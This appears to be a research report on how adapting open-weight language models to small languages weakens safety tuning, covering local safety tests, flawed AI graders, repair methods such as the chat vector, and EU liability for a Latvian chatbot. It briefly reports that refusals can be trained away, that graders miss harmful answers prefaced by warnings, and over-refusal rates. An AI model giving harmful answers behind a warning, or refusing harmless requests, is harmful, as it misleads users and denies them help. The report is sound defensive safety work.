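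Developers can train such refusals away. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 retrained with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. Ordinary language adaptation might also weaken political refusals by accident, just as it can weaken safety tuning. Slanted answers are harder to deal with than refusals because users may not notice that a fluent Hebrew paragraph follows an official line. Researchers have tested these models mainly in English and Chinese, so it is unclear how much of the slant remains in small languages. The question matters for SEA-LION and Dicta-LM, which have built on Qwen's weights, but not for Prelude, which copied only Qwen's architecture.

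American and European models also reflect assumptions in their training text. A model that learned about medicine mostly from American text may tell a user in Riga to call 911, or say that a drug is available without a prescription when Latvian pharmacies require one. It may explain tenants' rights under California law. Such answers sound helpful and contain nothing that refusals are meant to block. Training on text in the small language can correct some of these errors if the text covers the subject often enough.

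Training a model in a language does not guarantee that it will handle local topics safely. SahabatAI was built for Indonesia, yet Azmi and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers to between 25 and 45 percent of prompts about Indonesian sensitivities such as religion, ethnic traditions and separatism. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a starker case in Hausa, a major language of West Africa, where OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A developer who translated an English safety test into Hausa would have had no reason to include questions about those products.

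### Why translated tests miss local dangers

Translation is the cheapest way to make a test for a small language, and it fails first in small details. When Azmi and colleagues adapted English prompts for Indonesia, they replaced "social security number" with NIK, the Indonesian identity number. A literal translation would have tested whether the model protects a number that Indonesians don't have. They also changed names, measurements and the ethnic groups that the prompts insulted.

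Local slurs are harder because they have no English original to translate. Lim and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of harmful Singlish terms when they had it write model refusals. The list helped even though Singlish is a variety of English, so a grader or translator working in Estonian would probably need one too.

What counts as harm varies with the law. In the joint institutes' exercise, Canadian testers translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts no longer described misuse under Canadian law. Ukarapol and colleagues left 65 prompts about the monarchy out of their public dataset to comply with Thai regulations, so outside researchers cannot use it to test that category. Tasawong and colleagues had to add a "sensitive" label because local annotators disagreed about whether cases such as criticism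 of the Thai royal family were safe.

An answer can pass a translated test and still fail the user, for example by recommending the wrong crisis service. Suppose someone writes in Latvian about suicide, and the model declines to discuss methods and recommends calling 988. A grader checking for refusal would mark the answer as safe, but 988 is the American crisis line and is no help in Latvia. A local test would have to check whether the number is correct, whether the service still exists, and whether it answers in Latvian or only in Russian or English.

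Locally written tests can find dangers that translated ones miss. In Thai, attacks based on Thai culture succeeded more often than general ones. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025), which used questions written for South-East Asian users, found that nine models scored lower on safety than on any other subject. But writing such tests takes human labour. For *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a team wrote 5,717 prompts in Kazakh, modelled on questions from children and teenagers, and GPT-4o refused 28.2 percent of them. That rate is hard to interpret because a frightened teenager may need advice more than a refusal, and the figure doesn't show how many of the other answers were harmful.

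*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that tests based on free writing can confuse unsafe behaviour with basic language errors. The joint institutes saw this in Telugu, when one model answered a question about a person's parents with incoherent text that switched into English halfway through, which was neither a refusal nor useful help. As adaptation improves a model's grammar, its harmful answers may become understandable, and its measured rate of harmful answers will then rise even if its tendency to comply with harmful requests has not changed.

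### How far to trust an AI grader

Most of these studies used another AI model to grade the answers. Vij and colleagues compared the AI grader's labels with human labels and found that they differed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages.

Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent of answers, followed by Telugu at 15 percent and Mandarin at just under 11 percent. Rates for Korean, French and Farsi ranged from 6.7 to 8.9 percent.

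The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The AI grader often passed these answers because of the warning. The Cantonese testers also found that the grader passed answers that encouraged harmful ideas if they gave no detailed steps.

Zhang and colleagues got better results with a newer grader, GPT-5.2, which agreed with human evaluators on 93.2 to 96.6 percent of 300 answers (only 30 per language). Native speakers checked the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other foreign languages. Newer graders are probably more reliable, but these results provide little evidence of how well they grade Maltese.

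Small specialised graders are weaker. In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 1B scored 82.8 out of 100 for recognising harmful answers in English and 69.5 in South-East Asian languages. The same grader labelled the answers in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, so some of the 35 answers it labelled unsafe may be safe, and it may have missed other unsafe answers.

One remedy is to translate the answers into English before grading them, as Hawkins and colleagues did. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research in which translating first worked better than multilingual classifiers for detecting toxic text in most small languages. But translation can remove the slur that made an answer harmful.

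Automated tools can misjudge refusals. The joint institutes noted that models avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would seem impolite, so a search for phrases like "I cannot" would miss many refusals. A local toxicity detector can also class refusals as toxic. After Lim and colleagues had trained SEA-LION to refuse unsafe prompts, their tools classed 98.5 percent of its answers as refusals and 9.8 percent as toxic. These figures add up to 108.3 percent, so at least 8.3 percent of the answers counted as both. The detector may have reacted to refusals in which the model repeated the offensive words it was declining to use.

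Grading errors do not always spoil a before-and-after comparison. Let p be the true harmful-response rate, m the share of harmful answers that the grader misses and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If the grader's miss rate m and false-alarm rate f stay the same, the measured change is the true change multiplied by (1 − m − f). A mediocre grader then understates the change but gets its direction right. But adaptation can change both rates because it changes how the model writes. Suppose 10 percent of the model's answers are harmful both before and after adaptation, and the grader never flags a harmless answer. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers when the model's Latvian is poor but only a fifth once it is fluent, the measured rate rises from 5 to 8 percent even though the true rate hasn't changed.

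Native speakers can check for this by grading a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which is which. Two hundred answers from each would be enough to detect a rise as large as the one in Indonesian, from 5.2 to 19.3 percent. Reliably detecting the 3.5-point rise in Singlish would take several thousand.

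## Ways to keep or restore safety tuning during adaptation

A developer can protect a model's refusals while training it on the new language, repair them afterwards, or put filters around the finished product. One repair method takes almost no computing, but it depends on which version of the model the developer started from, so it helps to choose a method before training begins.

### Mixing in safety examples

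The simplest protection is to add harmful requests with good refusals to the training data. This supplies the term that the ordinary training objective lacks:

L = L_new + λ × L_safe

L_new is the loss on the new data, L_safe the loss on the safety examples, and λ sets how much the safety examples count.

Alssum and colleagues tested several ways of mixing safety examples into the new training data, using a Llama 2 model they had safety-tuned and one safety example for every 20 new ones. Their preferred method, dark experience replay, also stores the scores that the safety-tuned model gave to every possible next token, and penalises the new model for drifting from them. After training on 5,000 school mathematics problems and 250 safety examples, the model gave harmful responses 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent without the safety examples. The share of test problems solved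 fell from 24.8 to 22.0 percent.

Even fewer examples may be enough. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, 250 safety examples held the rate to 2.3 percent and 50 held it to 3.5 percent. But with 250 examples, the model refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary training on the same data.

Another method, learning without forgetting, needs no safety examples. It penalises changes in the model's final internal state as it reads the new data. In the same test it kept harmful responses to 2.7 percent and needless refusals to 3.0 percent, but harmful responses reached 55.6 percent when the harmful share of the data rose to a fifth. It also looks like a poor fit for language adaptation, because the developer wants to change the original model's internal state on Latvian text and the penalty would limit that change.

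Mixing looks weaker over several rounds of training. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo and colleagues made safety examples 10 percent of the data in each of three rounds. The model's safety score ended at 64.8, compared with 43.6 without the examples and 91.4 before the first round. That score also counts truthfulness and bias, which we would not expect refusal examples to restore, so the result conflicts less with the previous one than it seems.

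These tests were all in English. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in one language at a time, with and without 2,000 English safety examples. Adding the safety examples cut the harmful-response rate from 36.9 to 22.2 percent in Bengali, from 41.8 to 33.3 percent in Telugu and from 17.8 to 12.7 percent in Swahili, as graded by Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Used alone, the same 2,000 examples cut the English rate from 10.2 to 0.6 percent. The effect of English safety training thus carries over only partly to other languages.

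Mixing in safety examples at these rates suits instruction tuning better than continued pre-training. Five percent of the 3.5-billion-token Basque corpus would be 175 million tokens, or about 875,000 safety examples of 200 tokens each. Small teams don't have that many, so they would have to repeat a small set thousands of times or save their safety examples for instruction tuning.

### Selecting examples by their gradients

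Bach and colleagues use no safety examples. Their method removes the training examples on which the model's error is unusually low or high, and trains on the 20 percent of the data whose gradients are closest to the median in size. Over four rounds of English training, this cut the average harmful-response rate from 44.2 to 18.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 36.7 to 10.2 percent for Qwen2.5 7B.

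Part of the gain comes from training on less data. Training on a random fifth of the examples lowered Llama's rate to 31.9 percent. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, at 13.3 percent, but lowered task performance by 1.9 points. Selecting examples this way increases the computing required by 51 percent.

The method has a worse drawback for a small language, because it discards four fifths of the data. A developer with 10 billion tokens of Slovene can't spare 8 billion. The discarded text may also be the most useful, since a model that knows little Slovene will probably show large gradients on the sentences it could learn the most from.

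### Steering updates away from refusals

It is also possible to keep all the data and change the updates. Suppose that learning some Latvian sentences calls for a change of (3, 4) to two parameters, and that refusals depend on the first parameter alone. The safety direction is then s = (1, 0). The developer removes the part of the update g that lies along it:

g′ = g − (g · s) s = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

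The model still learns from the sentences, but only through the second parameter.

*SafeAnchor* does this with several directions in each layer, which Guo and colleagues estimate from 500 safety examples. About eight directions were enough to capture 90 percent of what they measured. The method relaxes the restriction in layers that matter less for safety, tests the model on 200 harmful requests after each round, and retrains it briefly on safety examples if refusals have dropped by more than 5 percent. Llama 2 7B kept a safety score of 85.2 after three rounds and scored 1.3 points lower on the new subjects than it did with ordinary training. A full run took almost eight hours on two A100 chips, which would cost about $31 at $2 an hour per chip.

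A simpler related method, A-GEM, changes an update only when the update would increase the loss on stored safety examples. Alssum and colleagues found that, with A-GEM, 0.9 percent of responses were harmful after training on harmless mathematics data, but 16.6 percent were harmful when a tenth of the training data was harmful.

Both methods may protect the wrong safety directions for a small language if the developer estimates them from English requests. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured models' internal refusal signals for harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most pairs of model and language, less than 10 percent of the English signal remained. Preserving the model's refusal signals perfectly would still leave a Hausa speaker with a model that seldom refuses. For either method to help much in Hausa, the developer would need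 safety examples in Hausa and a model that already refuses harmful requests in that language.

### The chat vector

A developer who has already finished training can borrow the original developer's safety tuning by arithmetic. Subtracting the original base model from its instruction-tuned version, parameter by parameter, gives the change that instruction and safety tuning made. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, add this difference to a base model that has since learned another language:

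new model = language-adapted base + (original instruction-tuned − original base)

A toy model with three parameters shows how it works.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Original instruction-tuned | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference (the chat vector) | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Language-adapted base | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| New model | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

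The new model has the tuned value for parameter 1, which only instruction tuning changed, and the language value for parameter 3, which only language training changed. Both kinds of training changed parameter 2, but in opposite directions, so its new value of 1.8 matches neither result. The method works to the extent that such conflicts are few or harmless, and there is no theoretical guarantee that they will be.

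Huang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and tested it on 200 prompts in each of seven risk categories. After ordinary Chinese instruction tuning, an average of 21.4 percent of its answers were unsafe. Adding the chat vector, which is the difference in weights between Meta's instruction-tuned and base models, reduced this to 3.4 percent. Giving Meta's instruction-tuned model the same Chinese training was less effective, leaving 7.9 percent unsafe. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and no human checked them.

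The calculation takes minutes on an ordinary server with enough memory. A developer can also scale each part. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, and to Māori, using

new model = base + α × (instruction-tuned − base) + β × (language model − base)

When α and β are both 1, this is the chat vector. In the toy example, halving α gives (1.1, 2.05, 0.9), which is closer to the language model. The merged 4-billion-parameter model answered 55 percent of Chichewa reading questions correctly, compared with 29 percent for Google's own version. Zamir and colleagues expect merging to preserve safety as well, but the benchmarks in their main comparison test knowledge, reasoning, translation and truthfulness, not refusals.

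### When the arithmetic breaks

The method fails most obviously when the adaptation changes the vocabulary. A model stores a row of numbers for every token, so the 10,000 rows added in the Irish adaptation of Llama 2 have no counterpart in Meta's models, and there is no difference to calculate or add for them. Huang and colleagues had the same problem with a Chinese adaptation of Mistral 7B, so they left out the input and output layers that depend on the vocabulary and added half of the difference to the remaining weights. The resulting model scored 7.77 out of 10 for conversation, against 7.34 for the adapted model's own chat version, but they did not report its safety.

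Replacing tokens is riskier than adding them because mistakes are easier to miss. The Estonian experiment swapped tokens one for one, so the table stayed the same size. The arithmetic would therefore run without an error message, but it would apply Meta's changes for an old token to an unrelated Estonian one. A developer has to exclude the rows for replaced tokens by hand.

Adding the vector can also make a model revert to English. One model adapted to Chinese gave only 20.9 percent of its answers to safety prompts in Chinese after the addition. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9 percent, but unsafe answers rose from 0.7 to 16.2 percent on average. Instruction tuning the model in Chinese before adding half the vector brought every answer into Chinese and cut unsafe answers to 0.4 percent. A small-language developer should therefore plan to do some instruction tuning of its own.

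The method can't be applied to Prelude, which was released only as a base model, because there is no tuned version from which to take a difference. If a developer has adapted an instruction-tuned model, its weights already include the difference, and adding it again would double it. It is also unclear how much language training a model can undergo before the method stops working. The Greek model Krikri was trained on about 35 times as many tokens as the Chinese one, and the further a model moves from its starting point, the less reason there is to expect a difference taken from the original models to work.

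### Merging with an English safety model

If the original developer's safety tuning is weak or unavailable, an adapting developer can train its own safety model and merge it with the model trained on the target language. Shin and Hwang trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the 2,000 English safety examples and other copies on each language. The existing technique of layer swapping takes the lowest and highest layers from the language-trained model and the middle layers from the safety-trained one, on the theory that the outer layers handle language and the middle ones behaviour. Shin and Hwang's version takes each layer from whichever model's training changed it more, and averages the two layers when the changes are similar in size.

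This cut the harmful-response rate from 41.8 to 24.5 percent in Telugu and from 36.9 to 24.8 percent in Bengali. TIES, an older merging method that drops small changes and resolves conflicts in their direction, did better in Bengali (19.7 percent) and Swahili, so the more elaborate selection has no clear advantage. The theory behind it also fits Bengali and Swahili poorly, because the division between outer and middle layers was visible in Korean but much less so in those two languages.

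As measured by Qwen3Guard, the language training hardly changed safety in Bengali or Telugu. In Bengali, the rate of unsafe responses was 36.6 percent before training and 36.9 percent after, so merging mostly improved on Meta's tuning rather than restoring it. In Korean, the training raised the rate from 36.1 to 54.8 percent, and merging cut it to 11.8 percent. However, the training did not improve the model's language skills much. Reading comprehension rose by two points in Bengali and fell by one in Swahili, so this is a weak test of whether merging preserves large gains.

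With Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, no method helped in Swahili. The rate was 27.9 percent after language training and between 29 and 32 percent after every kind of merging. Another grader, based on Gemma 3, put all these rates above 70 percent. When two graders differ by more than 40 points, a developer cannot tell from either whether a repair worked.

### Fresh safety tuning in Hausa

The most direct remedy is to repeat safety tuning in the small language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) did this for Hausa with Qwen2.5 7B in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*. They machine-translated 10,000 English examples, and human editors corrected 3,000 of them for grammar, meaning, formality and local setting. The meaning needed correcting because the translation software had softened harmful language. The researchers also dropped four risk categories they considered irrelevant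 to Hausa speakers. One of these was privacy, which a European developer could hardly leave out.

They compared training on good answers alone with a further round of DPO on pairs of answers. Google's Gemini graded the results.

| Version | Needless refusals | Helpfulness on ordinary requests | Language quality on harmful requests (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.02 |
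| 3,000 edited examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.24 |
| All 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.35 |
| All 10,000, then DPO | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.04 |

Gemini judged every version safe on all 500 harmful requests, including the untuned model, whose Hausa was too poor to help anyone do harm. When asked how to steal candles from an American shop, one DPO version gave a garbled history of the company, and Gemini counted similar replies as safe. The harmful-response rate therefore does not show whether tuning helped. Training on good answers made refusals more fluent but also led to more needless refusals, probably because the examples all came from risk categories. DPO removed most of the needless refusals but also nearly all of the fluency, because it rewards the model for preferring one answer over another, whether or not either is good Hausa.

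Adding the 7,000 unedited examples helped, but no model was trained on them alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the editing was worth its cost. The helpfulness scores may also be unreliable. When asked about *dahu*, a Hausa food made from millet, the model trained on all 10,000 examples described an animal-welfare organisation, and Gemini rated the answer helpful.

### Filters around the model

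A filter is a separate model that reads the user's request, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It does not change the adapted model's weights, so it cannot damage the model's command of the language. However, it protects only the service that runs it, because anyone who downloads the adapted model can leave the filter out.

A filter has to be tested in each language, and there is little evidence so far. Shin and Hwang compared Qwen3Guard with human labels on 50 prompts per language. It agreed with the humans on all the answers in Korean, 86 percent in Bengali and Telugu, and 70 percent in Swahili. With so few prompts, the true Swahili figure could be from about 56 to 81 percent. The human labelers also read machine translations into Korean rather than the original answers.

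Since most requests are harmless, a safety filter's false alarms matter as much as its misses. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the model fulfils 40 of those. A filter that catches 70 percent of harmful answers stops 28 and lets 12 through. If it also blocks 5 percent of answers to the 9,900 harmless requests, it wrongly blocks 495 answers.

Regional tools may do better. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes SEALGuard, a filter for South-East Asian languages, and the Hausa paper cites AfriGuard, a dataset for training filters in ten African languages. For languages without such tools, filtering an English translation is usually the better choice, as with grading, but translation can soften harmful wording, as it did in the text the Hausa editors had to correct, and an English filter would then miss the harm. Translation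 also adds delay, and if the developer uses a commercial service for it, customers' messages leave the developer's own systems, which running an open-weight model was often meant to prevent.

### The methods compared

The table gives harmful-response rates after the same training with and without each method, except for *SafeAnchor*, where it gives a score that is higher for safer models. Rates from different studies are not comparable because the studies used different requests and graders.

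| Method | Study | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | | | | |
| Replay with 250 safety examples | Alssum and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | Alssum and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 66.0% | 2.7% |
| Merging by largest change | Alssum and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 66.0% | 16.0% |
| Selection by gradient | Bach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 18.3% |
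| *SafeAnchor* (score out of 100) | Guo and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| **Traditional Chinese** | | | | |
| Chat vector | Huang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 21.4% | 3.4% |
| **Small languages** | | | | |
| English safety examples, Bengali | Shin and Hwang | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 22.2% |
| English safety examples, Telugu | Shin and Hwang | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8% | 33.3% |
| Layer merging, Bengali | Shin and Hwang | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 24.8% |
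| Layer merging, Telugu | Shin and Hwang | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8% | 24.5% |
| Layer merging, Swahili | Shin and Hwang | Qwen3 8B | 27.9% | 29.9% |

Several methods bring the share of harmful requests that models fulfil close to zero in English, but in the small languages the merged models still fulfil about a quarter or more. The chat vector is the most promising method for a team with little money, though its good safety results come from tests in Chinese, which has far more text than Latvian, and on a model Meta released in 2023.

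### What a team of five could afford

Based on documented projects, a thousand safety examples is a reasonable target for a small team. In English, 50 to 250 were enough to preserve existing refusals. The Hausa project edited 3,000, and Lemofouet and colleagues cite other work that got models to behave safely in small languages with about 1,000, by training them to write a short reason before refusing. Half of the examples should be harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look dangerous, the balance that Alssum and colleagues used in their original safety tuning. The thousand examples would make up about 5 percent of the data if mixed into 20,000 ordinary instructions.

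The Hausa paper does not report how many people edited its examples or how long they took, so the times below are assumptions.

| Task | Amount | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing machine-translated safety examples | 1,000 | 5 | 83 |
| Writing harmful test requests about local matters | 200 | 15 | 50 |
| Grading answers, with two readers for each | 600 | 2 per reader | 40 |
| Total | | | 173 |

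The 600 answers are the model's responses to the 200 harmful requests and 100 ordinary questions, before and after adaptation. The total is about 35 hours for each team member, or €6,900 in all at €40 an hour, which is 2.5 percent of the €280,000 estimated earlier for adapting a 30-billion-parameter model. Editing as many examples as the Hausa project did would take 250 hours. Writing 5,717 requests, as the Kazakh team did, would take more than 1,400 hours at this rate, which is not feasible.

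Native speakers on the team can edit the translations. At least some of the test requests should come from outsiders who know what goes wrong locally, such as a pharmacist, a teacher and a crisis-line worker. A few paid graders are probably better than a crowd offered prizes, since the Basque organisers had trouble with people clicking at random. Everyone who reads this material should be able to skip items, as the Hausa editors could.

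If the adapted model gives no harmful answers to 200 test requests, its true rate of harmful answers to such requests could still be as high as 1.5 percent. The 100 ordinary questions would usually reveal a rise in needless refusals from 10 to 25 percent, but not a rise from 10 to 15 percent.

A team with only about 110 hours should cut the number of safety examples to 250 and, if its starting model allows, add the chat vector. It should keep all 90 hours of writing and grading, because without them it cannot know whether either measure worked in its language.

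## Who answers for what the deployed model does

A team that runs short of money will be tempted to drop testing first. Several laws determine whether anyone can hold it accountable for that, and a hypothetical case shows how they interact. A firm in Riga with ten employees adapts a foreign open-weight model to Latvian, using less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and builds a chat assistant on it. A municipality buys the assistant to answer residents' questions about waste collection, school places and benefits. One resident, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, asks in Latvian whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain. The assistant tells him it is safe and suggests a dose. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of internal bleeding, and a week later he is in hospital.

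### Providers of models and providers of systems

The AI Act separates models from the systems that contain them. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes a model as a mathematical object and a system as the interface that people use. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the firm is not the provider of a model, so Articles 53 to 55 do not bind it. But it developed the assistant and sold it under its own name, so it is the provider of an AI system. The municipality, which uses the system in its work, is the deployer.

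Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, separates fine-tuners, who train a model further, from integrators, who build it into a product, and notes that one organisation can fill several roles. The Riga firm is both a fine-tuner and an integrator. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name. If the municipality instead ordered an assistant to its own specification and launched it under its coat of arms, it might be the provider, with the firm as its supplier.

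For an ordinary system, these roles carry few duties. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to let people know that they are dealing with AI and to mark generated content, as *ШІ у вашому продукті* (Каприця, 2026) reminds Ukrainian firms with European customers. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's knowledge of AI. The provider must therefore let the resident know that he is talking to a machine, but nobody has to tell him whether it was tested in Latvian.

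### When Article 25 moves the duties

The Act sets much stricter requirements for high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, make it accurate enough for its purpose and check that it complies with the rules. Deployers must arrange human oversight, keep automatic logs for at least six months and stop using a system that poses a risk. Under Article 25, someone else can become responsible for the provider's duties by changing such a system's purpose, putting their own name on it or substantially modifying it.

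Purpose matters most for a municipality. An assistant that explains how to apply for home care is not high-risk. If the social services department starts using it to decide who qualifies, that use falls in an area on the Act's high-risk list, and the municipality becomes the provider of a high-risk system. By Hacker and Holweg's reading, a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department runs a few job applicants through ChatGPT, even if a person checks the result and the rest of the hiring process uses no AI.

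The resident's question about ibuprofen has no such effect, because classification depends on the use the provider intends, not on what users ask. If the firm or the municipality advertised the assistant as a source of personal medical advice, it could count as a medical device and therefore become high-risk.

The rule on names applies when someone puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. Каприця warns that a company can no longer excuse itself as only a wrapper around GPT once it puts its logo on the product. Hacker and Holweg would extend the rule by analogy to general-purpose models, so a company offering someone else's model as "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider. An invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid this. The extension is hard to justify from the text, since Article 25 mentions only high-risk systems and a breach of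 a provider's duties can lead to a fine. The Commission's test for modified models is also based on compute, not names.

A change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Fine-tuning a benefits system on the municipality's own past decisions could qualify. The earlier provider must then give the new provider information and technical help, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

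Because the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, even a municipality that used the assistant to award benefits would not have to meet them until December 2027.

### No duty to test the Latvian answers

Under the AI Act, none of the parties had to check what the assistant says about medicines in Latvian.

| Party | Main duties under the AI Act | Duty to test health answers in Latvian |
|---|---|---|
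| Original developer | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; fewer documents for an open-source release | None; adversarial tests are compulsory only for models with systemic risk |
| Firm | Notice that users are dealing with AI, marking of generated text, staff knowledge | None |
| Municipality | Staff knowledge | None |

Hacker and Holweg illustrate the same gap with a harsher example, in which someone fine-tunes a powerful chatbot on hate speech. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it, and the duties of high-risk deployers do not apply to a chatbot. If the person who did the fine-tuning does not count as a provider, no one has to evaluate the result. Hacker and Holweg find this outcome so unconvincing that they use it to argue for a wider reading of the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, this is the outcome whenever the fine-tuning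 stays below the compute threshold.

Teichmann ties a party's duties to its control over the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer control their use, so the duties move to whoever deploys the model. In the Riga case, the original developer's duties pass to nobody, because the assistant is not high-risk. Article 53 requires only paperwork, which a developer can supply even for a model that gives dangerous advice, though Teichmann reads it as requiring developers to reduce risks before release.

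The General Product Safety Regulation, another EU law, may narrow the gap. It requires businesses to sell consumers only safe products and to analyse the risks first. Its definition of a product does not mention software, and Hacker and Holweg report an argument that the definition covers only software embedded in physical goods. The Commission's guidance, however, includes apps and other intangible products. If the guidance is right, the firm had to consider foreseeable questions about health, although the regulation sets no minimum number of Latvian test questions.

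The two laws also differ on whether the accident must be reported. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk, so neither the firm nor the municipality has to report this one. Under the product safety regulation, the firm would have to notify the authorities of a serious injury that its product caused.

### The new product liability rules

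The resident's best chance of compensation is product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. According to the recitals of the new Product Liability Directive, in the text put to the European Parliament, liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The directive extends these rules to software, including AI. It covers products put into circulation after 8 December 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, and member states had until 9 December to change their national laws.

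Latvia chose to write a new law. The official note on the bill, TAP portāls' *Anotācija (ex-ante) 26-TA-668* (2026), gives 9 December 2026 as the starting date, but in late July the text was still a draft on the government's legislation portal. The law firm Covington's tracker of national laws (2025), as updated on 17 August 2026, listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted theirs and did not mention Latvia. Sweden expects to be late. Its bill, described in Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), would take effect on 1 January 2027.

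A delay in Latvia would hurt the resident, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private firm. He would have to rely on the existing act, the Saeima's *On Liability for Defects of Goods and Services*, which defines goods as movable tangible property, electricity and gas. A court must read that act in line with the directive as far as it can, but it would struggle to read "tangible" as including a chatbot.

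Which rules apply also depends on when the firm put the assistant on the market. If it did so in October 2026, the old rules apply even to an injury in 2028. Under the Latvian bill, however, a software update that substantially modifies a product creates a new product on the day of the update, so retraining the model in 2027 would probably bring the assistant under the new rules.

### Can bad advice be a defect?

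The firm's strongest defence is that the resident followed bad information, and information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that inaccurate health advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. A reader had sued the publisher of an Austrian newspaper after suffering a toxic reaction, because a column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The note on Latvia's bill keeps this distinction by treating software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but not the content of digital files such as e-books.

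A chatbot fits the first category better. The newspaper only printed a sentence that a person had written, whereas the assistant produced the sentence itself, in a way shaped by the firm's training. If courts excluded everything a language model writes, the decision to cover AI software would mean little for chatbots. The question is still open, though, and a careful lawyer for the firm would raise it first.

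If the answer about ibuprofen is not a product defect, the resident might be able to claim under Latvian law that it is a defect in a service. EU law has no strict liability for services, but Latvia's bill keeps the country's own rule imposing it. According to TAP portāls, that rule covers services with a direct or indirect effect on human life or health. He would still have to persuade a court that an information service about bins and schools affects health, even indirectly, and that a municipality offering it free counts as a service provider under the law.

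Assuming the assistant counts as a product, it is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court considers the product's intended purpose, its foreseeable use and misuse, and the needs of its intended users. A municipality's residents include old and ill people, some of whom will ask an official-looking assistant about their medicines. The public can reasonably expect such an assistant to refer a question about warfarin to a doctor or pharmacist, even though it cannot expect every answer to be right.

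A line under the chat window saying "do not rely on this for medical advice" would not be enough to free the firm from liability. The Latvian note states that warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every possible side effect. The note also offers the firm some protection, since it says that the existence of a better assistant does not prove that this one is defective.

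The law covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and loss of private data. Latvia's bill adds compensation for pain and suffering, which the directive leaves to each country. The resident could therefore claim his medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for his pain. If the assistant had instead given him the wrong deadline for a housing benefit, he would have no claim under these rules, because they do not cover purely financial loss. Hacker and Holweg point out that the rules do not cover defamation or discrimination either.

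### Who counts as the manufacturer

Whoever develops a product, or puts their own name on it, is its manufacturer. The Riga firm is the assistant's manufacturer because it built and sold it. This would be true even if the firm had left the foreign model unchanged, since a manufacturer is also responsible for defective components it chooses to include. The firm's size does not affect the resident's claim.

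The resident can also sue the original developer, as the manufacturer of a component, if that component was defective and caused the harm. The developer and the firm would then each be liable for the whole sum, and the resident could collect it from either. The developer is likely to argue that it gave the weights away and that the defect arose later, when the firm retrained the model. The second argument is stronger, because the bill excludes free and open-source software only if someone developed or supplied it outside commercial activity, and a company that publishes weights to attract customers is probably acting commercially.

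Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. To decide whether a modification is substantial, national courts first look for criteria in product safety law. If there are none, under the Latvian note any change that alters the product's intended functions, its compliance with safety requirements or its risk profile is substantial.

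The Commission's one-third rule is not among these criteria. It interprets the AI Act and does not cover compensation, so a modification far below a third can still be substantial. The Indonesian model SahabatAI gave unsafe answers far more often than the Gemma model it was built on, which would have been a good argument that its risk profile had changed.

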